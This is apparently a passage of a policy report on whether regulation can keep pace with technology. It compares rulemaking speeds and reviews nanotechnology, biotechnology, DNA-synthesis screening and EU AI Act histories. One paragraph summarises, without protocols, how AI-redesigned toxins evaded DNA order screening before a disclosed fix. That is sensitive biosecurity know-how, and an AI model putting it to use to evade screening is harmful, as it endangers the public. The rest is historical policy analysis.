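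Both points are good, but Pierce overreaches when he applies the EPA's ratio to Interior and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years. By his own account, routine rules are easy to write, so they shouldn't need years of preparation. He also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large number of high-stakes rules. His example of rulemaking without interference from judges is a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat explosions. The board took up to five years to do what was needed, which included writing a whole set of rules, while the EPA now takes about that long to write one.

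Yackee and Yackee's results are therefore strong evidence that rulemaking did not stall, but weak evidence about the few rules that matter most for a dangerous technology. Even for those rules, procedure is only one cause of delay. GAO found that the amount of review, the complexity of the issues and whether managers made the rule a priority all mattered. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies hurry a rule through when the political climate suits them and delay it when it doesn't.

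Agencies sometimes never write the rules that a statute allows or requires. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee 2016) traced 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that let the U.S. Department of the Interior make rules, and only 41 percent had led to one by 1990. Many of the statutes permitted rules without requiring them, but 27 of the 72 that did require them had also produced none. Congress could make a rule more likely by setting a deadline, but it did so in only 7 percent of the statutes.

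### How long revision takes

There is much less evidence about how quickly democracies correct their laws and rules, partly because studies of revisions leave out bad laws that nobody has fixed. Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA kept changing many of its air-pollution rules for years after they were supposedly final, in response to lawsuits and petitions. These changes were a kind of correction, but they also left companies unsure for years what they would have to do.

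The EU took more than six years to replace its first general data protection law, which it had adopted in 1995, when few Europeans had used the web. The Commission proposed the replacement in January 2012, about 16 years after the original law was adopted. The Parliament and governments adopted the new law in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018.

American agencies can act faster in an emergency, or for another good cause, by issuing a final rule without first publishing a proposal. GAO found in 2012 that agencies had asked for comments after issuing 63 percent of the major rules they made this way, and that they frequently changed or finalised the rules in response. GAO later found that the share had risen. If officials read the comments, this process is close to what advocates of agile governance want.

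### When legislatures move fast

The United States passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of bombing Hiroshima in August 1945. In October, supporters introduced a bill that the War Department had already drafted. Scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the bill's secrecy rules and the power it gave the military. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control, and President Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. The extra months probably produced a better law, but it still contained serious mistakes. It cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb under wartime agreements that most members of Congress knew nothing about. It also kept reactors and their fuel under government ownership. Congress took until 1954 to open nuclear power to private companies and until 1958 to restore full cooperation with Britain.

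The largest pandemic relief law of 2020, the CARES Act, passed far more quickly. Senate Republicans introduced a draft on March 19, and President Trump signed the final version, worth about $2 trillion, on March 27. Congress had wanted to replace people's lost wages, but many states' old computer systems could not calculate individual amounts, so it added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Most recipients received more than they had earned at work. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion of the government's pandemic aid to businesses might have gone to fraudsters, while the agency put the figure at about $36 billion. Despite the waste, a better-designed programme that arrived in September would probably have been worse for people who lost their jobs in March.

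The EU's COVID certificate let people prove in any member state that they had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered. The Commission proposed it on March 17, 2021, and the Parliament and governments signed the regulation on June 14, less than three months later. Officials had already been working on common technical standards. To save time, the Commission skipped its usual assessment of the law's likely effects. Legislators set the regulation to expire after a year, which limited the damage a mistake could do, and later extended it for another year. The European Parliament passed more laws than usual during the pandemic, but its own review says that negotiating by video weakened trust between the institutions and made transparency harder.

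In all three cases people could see the danger, broadly agreed on what they wanted, and had drafts or technical work to start from. Three successes are not enough to tell which of these mattered most, but a lack of agreement seems to have delayed the next round of American relief. In the summer of 2020 the virus was still spreading and both parties had drafts, but they disagreed for months about how much to spend and on what. Congress passed the $900 billion bill only in December.

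Visible danger is a poor trigger for legislation on the worst technological risks. If legislators wait until mirror bacteria are making people ill, even a law passed in eight days will come too late. Drafts are the easiest of the three to prepare in advance.

### Whether China is faster

China had rules for generative AI in force less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023. The final rules came out in July and took effect on August 15, four months after the draft. These were agency rules, so the fair comparison is with American agencies, which took about four years in GAO's sample. The Chinese regulator also had a head start, because it had recently written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and audio.

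The Chinese regulator revised its draft during those four months, after companies and academics objected. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful, which is close to impossible with text from the internet, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The regulator instead asked only for effective steps to improve the data, dropped the three-month limit, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. It kept the requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist values", which is harder for a Chinese company to criticise.

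Chinese laws are often delayed. In "Authoritarian Gridlock?" (2020), the political scientist Rory Truex found that about half of the laws in China's legislative plans missed their target period, and about one in eight took more than ten years. Chinese ministries block each other much as parties do elsewhere.

Democracies are probably better than autocracies at correcting mistakes, because journalists, courts and opposition parties can all publicise them. In *The 30-Day problem*, an Oxford student essay, Enow argues that China's Covid-tracking apps wrongly confined millions of people because nobody could effectively challenge them. The essay offers little evidence for the number, but the mechanism is plausible. China also kept its one-child policy until 2015, more than twenty years after the birth rate had fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. But democracies can be slow to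 correct mistakes too. The US Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogens in food.

### How far a capability grows during the delay

People who worry about the pacing problem often compare these durations with the speed of AI. If a capability doubles every d months and a rule takes L months, then by the time the rule arrives the capability has grown by a factor of

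2^(L/d)

The EU's AI Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. METR originally estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about 52-fold in 40 months. At METR's latest estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months, it would grow about 2,200-fold.

| Procedure | Months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
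| EU COVID certificate, proposal to signature | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| China's generative AI rules, draft to effect | 4 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Average EU law agreed at first reading | 17 | 5 times | 26 times |
| The 40-month rule | 40 | 52 times | 2,200 times |
| Average rule in GAO's sample | 48 | 116 times | 10,000 times |

The length of the tasks AI can do has been growing exponentially, so halving the time it takes to make a rule reduces the growth over that time to its square root. At the latest doubling time, a rule that takes 20 months to make would face 47-fold growth, instead of 2,200-fold for one that takes twice as long. These results are just as sensitive to errors in the doubling time, and the trend may not last. After 2,200-fold growth, an AI that can now do a 40-hour task would be able to do one that takes a person 44 working years, and nobody has a test for tasks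 that long.

Even if the trend held, the 2,200-fold increase would be in the length of tasks, not in danger. Harm also depends on who uses a system, for what, and with what safeguards. One doubling might enable a model to help someone make a weapon, after the previous ten made little difference. The formula also assumes that technology advances regardless of the law. Goldberg's *Culture Clash* (1994) describes a "regulatory gap" in which inventions that did well among scientists stall when they reach the lawyers, and nuclear energy is a leading example. A slow government can hold back a technology that needs its permission, but most AI software doesn't need permission.

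How out of date a rule will be depends on what the rule refers to, so the factor does not show this either. The cost of reading a human genome fell almost 900-fold between late 2007 and early 2012, yet the 2008 ban on genetic discrimination made just as much sense afterward because it never mentioned the cost. American export controls on supercomputers, however, relied on a limit on computing speed. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded that limit, and the government had to raise it.

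## How governments responded to nanotechnology and biotechnology

The average time democracies take to make rules doesn't show whether the delay causes harm. Nanotechnology and biotechnology have been around long enough to check. If the pacing problem is as serious as Marchant thinks, their histories should include concerns that officials took years to respond to, while the technology caused harm or became hard to control.

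### The Drexler–Smalley dispute and the 2003 act

By 2003, Bill Joy's warning about machines that copy themselves had appeared in the record of a US House of Representatives hearing, along with a note that many experts thought it belonged in science fiction. Congress was then working on a bill to fund nanotechnology research. One version required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The final version replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as they do in a growing crystal. The New Atlantis, a magazine that sympathised with Drexler, complained that the new wording made the study useless because chemists could already do self-assembly.

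The NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies working on ordinary nanomaterials, had lobbied for the change. According to the magazine, one of its officials admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea of a plot, but the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither scientists nor Congress wanted to spend time on "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". His members had a commercial reason to keep their sunscreens and fabrics from being associated with runaway self-replicating machines, or "grey goo".

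Richard Smalley's influence on the bill is harder to establish. His best-known exchange with Drexler, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, appeared on December 1, 2003. Congress had already passed the bill, and President Bush signed it two days later, so the exchange cannot have changed the text. But Smalley had been making the same objections since 2001, and he was a leading advocate of the federal research programme. He also worried that speculation about dangers would reduce public support for the field.

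Drexler wanted the research too, and thought the dangers made it more urgent. He and Smalley disagreed about the chemistry. Drexler argued that a machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by holding molecules in chosen positions, so that the wrong ones never met. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction unless something like an enzyme surrounds them and guides their atoms. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. In *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, Hughes describes officials who refused to pay for experiments without a feasibility study, and refused a feasibility study because there were no experiments. Hughes firmly sides with Drexler, so he may not have presented the officials' reasons fairly.

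The US Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The EPA, which would have to judge whether many nanomaterials were safe, was to get about $25 million of that (less than 1 percent), although other agencies could also fund safety research. The act partly addressed Joy's fear by requiring a second study, on responsible development, to consider self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

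Congress had dropped its question about molecular manufacturing, but the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) answered it briefly, alongside its review of self-assembly. The committee pointed out that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If one join in a thousand goes wrong, a product with 10,000 joins will come out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's proposed machines might avoid this problem, and the committee accepted that his arguments used established science. But it said the arguments did not amount to a research plan, and it recommended funding work that could produce experimental demonstrations. The act had asked for the review by June 2005, but the delay did little harm because nobody was close to building an assembler.

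### Britain's quick assessment

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Thirteen months later, they reported that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about free nanoparticles and nanotubes, which can enter the air, water or body. Few researchers had studied what happens when people inhale manufactured nanoparticles, so the academies drew on what was known about air pollution and asbestos. They recommended that factories and laboratories treat these materials as hazardous, that nobody use free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater, and that the government help set up a research centre costing £5–6 million a year for ten years. They also wanted chemicals law to treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new substance.

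The UK government learned quickly, and most of what it learned still looks right. It published its response in March 2005 (Hansard, 2005). By 2006 the Royal Society was urging ministers to involve independent scientists more in the follow-up.

In the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), Andrew Maynard, an adviser to an American nanotechnology policy project, reviewed the five years since the academies' 2004 report. Britain still had no dedicated research centre. Researchers had counted 45 sites around the world where people were releasing free nanoparticles to clean soil and groundwater, which the academies had advised against. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist who had helped write the 2004 report, was less critical. He wrote that the government had provided almost no new money, but a substantial research effort had started anyway. He also thought medical research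 funders would reasonably rank a theoretical risk from nanoparticles below pandemics, vaccines and diseases of the brain. If he was right, ministers understood the problem well enough but had other spending priorities.

### Twelve years to an American reporting rule

Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, traces the warning about carbon nanotubes to 1992, when the industrial hygienist Gerald Coles wrote to *Nature* that very thin man-made fibres might endanger workers. In 1998 *Science* ran a piece on whether nanotubes would be the next asbestos, and some nanoscientists, including Smalley, played down the danger. Poland and colleagues published their mouse study in 2008. That October the EPA announced that nanotubes were not necessarily the same substance as graphite, so companies might have to submit them for review before making them. Rejeski counts more than fifteen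 years from warning to action and considers the delay a failure of early warning.

Most other nanomaterials did not go through that review. The main American chemicals law identifies a substance by its molecules, so tiny particles of titanium dioxide count as the same chemical as large ones, even if they behave differently. In June 2005, the EPA held its first public meeting about a voluntary reporting scheme to find out what was on the market. After consulting an advisory committee, publishing drafts and holding more meetings, it launched the scheme in January 2008.

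Few companies took part in EPA's voluntary reporting program. The agency's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) says that it contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December 2008 it had received submissions from 29 companies and associations, covering 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to help develop new test data. After comparing the submissions it had received by September with two public databases, the agency estimated that companies were probably selling 91 existing chemicals in nanoscale form. The submissions mentioned 28 of these, and only 15 as commercial products. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) put the coverage at less than 10 percent of more than 1,000 nanomaterials. This is compatible with EPA's figures, because one chemical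 can come in many sizes and shapes.

The EPA called the interim results a success, but admitted that very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Some companies probably had no such studies to send. Rejeski points out that experts had warned the agency that a voluntary scheme would fail without stronger incentives and a threat to make participation mandatory. Rejeski adds that a similar British scheme was already failing while the EPA prepared its own. The EPA could therefore have learned from the British scheme before starting its own.

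A binding rule took much longer. The EPA proposed one in April 2015 and published the final version in January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes it as the first federal environmental rule to require reporting specifically on nanoscale materials. The rule was modest, and the EPA explains that it requires companies to report once, and only what they already know about exposure and safety. EPA (2017) set a start date of May 12, but the agency later moved it to August 14. *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* (2018) reports that the agency published its final guidance for companies on the day the rule took effect.

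Twelve years had passed since the first public meeting, but the formal rulemaking took less than two of them. This fits Richard Pierce's complaint that studies of rulemaking start measuring too late. It isn't clear that the rule needed twelve years, given that France had required companies to declare their nanomaterials every year since 2013.

### European definitions and registration

The European Union first had to decide what a nanomaterial was. In 2011 the Commission recommended defining it as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. A particle 1,000 nanometres across weighs as much as 8,000 particles of the same substance that are 50 nanometres across. A powder with equal numbers of each is a nanomaterial under this definition, even though the small particles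 make up only about 0.01 percent of its weight.

The Commission was supposed to review the definition by 2014, according to 3E, a company that sells compliance services. The review ran from 2013 to 2021, and the European Commission (2022) adopted a new recommendation in June 2022. The new definition kept the count and the threshold of one half. Eight years was a long time for such a small change, although legislators and companies could keep using the old definition during the review.

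Registration under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, mattered more. Companies that sell a substance in large enough quantities must register it and supply safety data. REACH took effect in 2007 without specific data requirements for nanomaterials. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018), the European Commission conceded that without data on nanoforms, nobody could tell whether companies had assessed the risks properly. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH nano revisions adopted*, officials drafted the regulation in October 2017, the Commission adopted it in December 2018, and it applied from January 2020. By then, more than fifteen years had passed since the British academies asked for something similar.

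The EU can move much faster once a scientific body has reached a conclusion. In May 2021 its food safety authority decided it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food additive. Titanium dioxide is a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles. A ban took effect in February 2022, and companies had six months to adjust.

### Whether the delay did harm

Rejeski reports that nanotechnologies take ten to twelve years to get from invention to market. The EPA's reporting rule took twelve years, so the agency could have finished before most of the products went on sale if it had started at the time of invention, but it started when they were already in the shops. The number of consumer products that manufacturers described as using nanotechnology rose from about 50 in 2005 to 1,300 by the end of 2010.

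That growth was fast but did not accelerate, and Rejeski's counts fit a straight line almost perfectly, at somewhat over 200 new products a year. The counts also relied on manufacturers' claims. When the EPA checked 606 of the products in 2008, it could not identify any nanomaterial in 66 of them. Nanotechnology is a poor example of exponential change overwhelming a government, because the EPA fell behind a technology that was advancing at a steady pace.

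Nobody was known to have suffered harm from engineered nanomaterials by 2009, according to both Maynard and Seaton. This is encouraging but not conclusive. If nanotubes did act like asbestos, a worker who breathed them in 2005 might not fall ill until the 2030s or later, and without good exposure records, doctors might not recognise the cause. Still, the harm was probably small, because exposure to free nanotubes was limited to a few workplaces and early studies suggested that they do not easily escape into the air as single fibres.

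Acting sooner could also have gone wrong. In 2003 the most famous fear about nanotechnology was grey goo, and a strict law passed that year might have restricted machines that nobody could build while leaving out the particles already on sale. But this was no longer a good reason to wait after July 2004, when the British academies explained which danger deserved attention. A duty to report what companies were making would have been cheap, easy to repeal, and just as sensible in 2005 as in 2017.

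Faster legislation would not have produced the missing toxicology data. Rejeski cites an estimate that testing 190 nanomaterials would cost between $249 million and almost $1.2 billion, and that the most thorough programme would take 34 to 53 years. Governments could shorten this by testing similar materials in groups and starting with those most suspected of causing harm, but they would still need laboratories and money. Jennifer Kuzma, a policy scholar quoted by the New Haven Independent, doubted that pacing was the most serious problem and asked who controls the speed of innovation. She thought people were too quick to dismiss slowing down to deliberate. Marchant agreed that slowing the technology would help, but did not expect it to happen. The British advice to limit workers' exposure to nanotubes until the tests were done was a cheap way of doing part of what Kuzma suggested.

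### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

Biologists raised concerns about genetic engineering before it was widely practised. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen demonstrated an easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. A committee led by Berg published a letter in July 1974 that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

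In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after scientists had published a letter calling for a pause on some of the experiments.

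The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Laboratories ranged from P1, which required little more than good habits, to P4, which was sealed and under negative pressure. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent over a year creating a strain that needed nutrients absent from the human gut, so it would die if it escaped. Researchers working with a more worrying gene needed a more secure laboratory, a weaker strain or both.

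NIH began relaxing these rules within three years. By then, researchers had learned more about how poorly laboratory bacteria survive elsewhere. Government scientists also tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH revised the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The first medicine made with the new technique, human insulin produced by bacteria, won American approval in October 1982.

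This is the best example of fast correction in either field's history, probably in part because the guidelines were conditions on research grants, which NIH could change without asking Congress. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already asked a board of citizens to review local research when members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977. None of the bills passed. If one had, relaxing the rules might have required another statute, and the Delaney Clause shows how long that can take. The disadvantage of grant conditions was that they did not bind private companies, although most said they would comply.

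The Asilomar participants also left out biological weapons and most ethical questions, and many of them had careers that depended on the outcome. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the precautions had wasted time on an imaginary danger. The danger did turn out to be small, so the guidelines look excessive in hindsight, and nobody knows whether they would have contained a serious danger.

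### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversy is over a small set of experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH helped fund both projects. Supporters hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds, while critics feared an accident or that someone would use the results to make a weapon.

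The first responses were fast. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in January 2012, and two months later the US government ordered its agencies to review research on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014, a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

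The pause lasted 38 months and initially affected 21 projects, about half of which NIH soon exempted. The government used the time to commission a long study of risks and benefits and to consult an advisory board. Some people now propose a similar pause for AI, to allow time for learning. The study could not settle whether the benefits of the research outweighed its risks, because the probability of a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic is very low and very uncertain, and nobody can put a reliable number on the benefits of knowing which mutations to look for. In December 2017 the government resumed funding, subject to a special review. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects over the next few years, which critics took as evidence that the definition of research requiring review was too narrow.

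Covid-19 made the subject much more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, giving universities until May 6, 2025, to prepare for it to take effect. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. That July, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which had not been a focus of the earlier debate about bird flu. Officials missed the September deadline for the new policy.

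The American government was able to act quickly. It twice stopped research within a day, without legislation. But it took three years to decide what should follow the first pause, and it replaced its next attempt, the 2024 policy, before that policy applied, so no one could find out whether it worked. By then, a university could have spent a year preparing to comply with it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

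Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous organism. Software compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, staff ask whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The need for such checks became clear in 2002, when Eckard Wimmer's team in New York assembled a working poliovirus from DNA bought by mail order. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

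Companies that sell synthetic DNA responded before governments did. Several large ones formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common standard for screening orders. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, but neither the standard nor the guidance covered every supplier. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. In 2023 MIT researchers tested the screening, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them.

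The United States again tried to set rules through grants. A framework published in April 2024 required researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. It covered sequences of at least 200 letters, a minimum that was to drop to 50 in October 2026 because customers could otherwise buy short pieces and join them. The requirement was due to begin in late April 2025. Nine days later, the executive order that cancelled the gain-of-function policy also told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they also missed.

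Few people opposed screening itself. The order called for stronger enforcement, as did the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, which McGinnis praised for removing regulation. In early 2026 senators from both parties introduced a bill to require companies to screen regardless of who their customers were. This agreement was evidently not enough to keep a rule in force while officials improved it.

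Britain published its own voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies to screen orders and customers. If the act took the 17-month average for EU laws agreed at first reading, it would pass in about May 2027, 25 years after Wimmer's team synthesized poliovirus. Companies would then need time to comply.

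Technical fixes have come faster than legal ones. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins so that their DNA no longer resembled that of the originals, and found that screening software missed many of them. The team privately warned the software's developers, who improved it within about a year. On average, the new versions caught 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team published its results in October 2025, after the fix. A law requiring companies to keep up with the best available screening would not have needed amending after this discovery, unlike one that listed forbidden sequences.

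### Policy on mirror life

In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues warned against mirror bacteria and asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create them. As with the 1974 letter, some of the people giving up the research had wanted to do it. But Berg's committee expected to resume work once it had suitable precautions, whereas Adamala's group wanted nobody to create mirror bacteria at all. In 2025 a bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but its recommendations are not binding.

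Existing rules are poorly suited to mirror life. Many biosecurity rules rely on lists of known pathogens, and no mirror organism exists yet to be listed. The NIH guidelines cover modified DNA that can pair with natural DNA, which mirror DNA generally cannot do, so it is unclear how far they apply. A legislature could fix this fairly easily by naming the organism it wants to prohibit, but deciding which earlier steps toward making it to restrict will be harder.

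NIH produced its first guidelines in less than two years, which suggests that the decade or more the scientists expected should be enough time, but the American reporting rule for nanomaterials took twelve years. Banning the creation of the organism now would cost very little, because nobody is making money from it. Collingridge's dilemma is unusually mild here, since people understand the feared harm well enough to argue about it before anyone has an investment to protect.

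### Comparing the two histories

| Concern | First prominent warning | Official response | Rule in force | State of the technology by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials, United States | 1992 | Public meeting, 2005 | Reporting duty, August 2017 | Well over 1,000 products on sale |
| Nanomaterials, EU | 2004 | Definition, 2011 | Registration data, January 2020 | In wide use |
| Genetic engineering, United States | 1973 | NIH committee, late 1974 | Guidelines, June 1976 | Research only; first medicine in 1982 |
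| Gain-of-function, United States | 2011 | Review policy, 2012 | Funding pause, 2014; special review, 2017 | Altered bird flu had spread between ferrets |
| DNA synthesis, United States | 2002 | Voluntary guidance, 2010 | Due April 2025; replacement ordered in May | Horsepox rebuilt from mail-order DNA |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | UNESCO committee, 2025 | No binding rule from that response | No mirror cell |

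Governments acted faster on biotechnology, mainly when they could attach conditions to research money. A funding agency can set such conditions quickly because it doesn't need a new law. The EPA could not use grant conditions to regulate companies that sold nanoparticles. Grant conditions are also easy to cancel, as the events of May 2025 showed, and they don't apply to anyone who works without public money. This gap mattered little in 1976, when almost all genetic engineering took place in universities and institutes that depended on NIH, but it matters more now that private companies do so much of the work.

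How much governments learned about a technology's risks depended mostly on whether anyone could run a safe and decisive test. Scientists could give altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory and observe the effects. Toxicologists could also test nanotubes, but they had too little money to test the many kinds. The dispute about gain-of-function research has lasted so long partly because no acceptable experiment can measure the chance of a pandemic. New evidence also made it easier to correct policy. NIH relaxed its guidelines because it had new evidence and the power to act on it, while the European Commission spent eight years reviewing a definition because no discovery had made a decision urgent.

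These comparisons rest on a few cases that differ in many ways at once. Biologists in the 1970s were a small community who mostly knew each other, and Asilomar may have succeeded more because of that than because of the rules. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the United States had left genetic engineering alone, so no one can tell whether caution prevented an accident or none would have happened anyway. Similarly, the lack of known victims of nanomaterials could mean that delay was harmless or that the people at risk were lucky.

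The length of a regulatory delay depends on which warning it is measured from. The United States began requiring reporting on nanomaterials in 2017, 25 years after Coles's 1992 letter and nine years after the mouse experiments of 2008. Coles's concern turned out to have some merit, but many people write to journals about dangers that never appear, and historians of slow regulation rarely mention their letters. An official in 1992 could not have known which warnings to take seriously, and a government that acted on all of them would have made many unnecessary rules.

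## How governments have responded to AI since 2021

American regulators began work on nanomaterials when products containing them were already on sale. The European Commission moved earlier on AI, proposing a general law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, the kind that soon worried people most.

### The EU's AI Act

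The Commission modelled its proposal on product safety law, which regulates a product according to its intended use. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Most of its duties applied to "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Makers of such software would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and let people oversee it. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

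EU governments noticed before ChatGPT appeared that the draft AI Act did not specifically address general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the member governments' talks, suggested a clause that would have exempted most makers of these systems. France took over the chair and suggested covering them instead. The governments settled their position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left most of the details for the Commission to decide later. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed its own rules for these models. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and proposed codes of conduct instead, which put the whole law in doubt.

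EU negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act in December 2023. The act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI began to apply in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

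An EU law agreed at first reading takes 17 months on average. At that speed, the AI Act would have passed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, with weak or no rules for general-purpose models. The slow pace probably improved the law. Legislators could have amended an earlier law, but they would have had to do so almost immediately.

### The 2026 amendment

The newest parts of the act have taken effect faster than the oldest.

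| Part of the act | First formal text | Applies from | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
| General-purpose models | December 2022 | August 2025 | 32 |
| High-risk systems sold on their own | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk systems inside other products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |
| Ban on nudification apps | March 2026 | December 2026 | About 8 |

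The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In its preamble, legislators blamed late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The act uses general terms, requiring "appropriate" accuracy and effective human oversight, so without standards a company has to guess what an inspector will accept. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies.

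The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models were less exposed to delay than its rules for high-risk systems because they depended on fewer people. They apply to a small number of companies, which the European Commission supervises itself. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for these models in about ten months, finishing two months late. The high-risk rules depend on private standards bodies, which work by consensus, and on authorities in 27 countries.

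The amendment itself moved quickly. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025. Talks failed in late April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, and succeeded on May 7 after nine hours of bargaining. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new law took effect on July 27, about eight months after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls "the very last minute". The deadline probably helped, because without an agreement companies would have faced duties that nobody could yet explain to them.

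The same law banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced thousands of such images, including some of minors. The European Parliament called for a ban that March in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a statement of its negotiating position. The ban took effect on December 2, less than a year after the outcry. It covers pictures, video and audio, as well as sexual material involving children. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

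Legislators designed the ban to last. It covers apps made to produce such images, and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and work in practice, so the duty becomes stricter as the technology improves, without another amendment. Enforcement lags in some countries. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The EU wrote the rule quickly, but those countries still lack the kind of national office whose absence also delayed the high-risk duties.

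### Compute thresholds

A law on the most powerful models needs some way to identify them, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Most legislators have chosen the amount of computation, or compute, used in training. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

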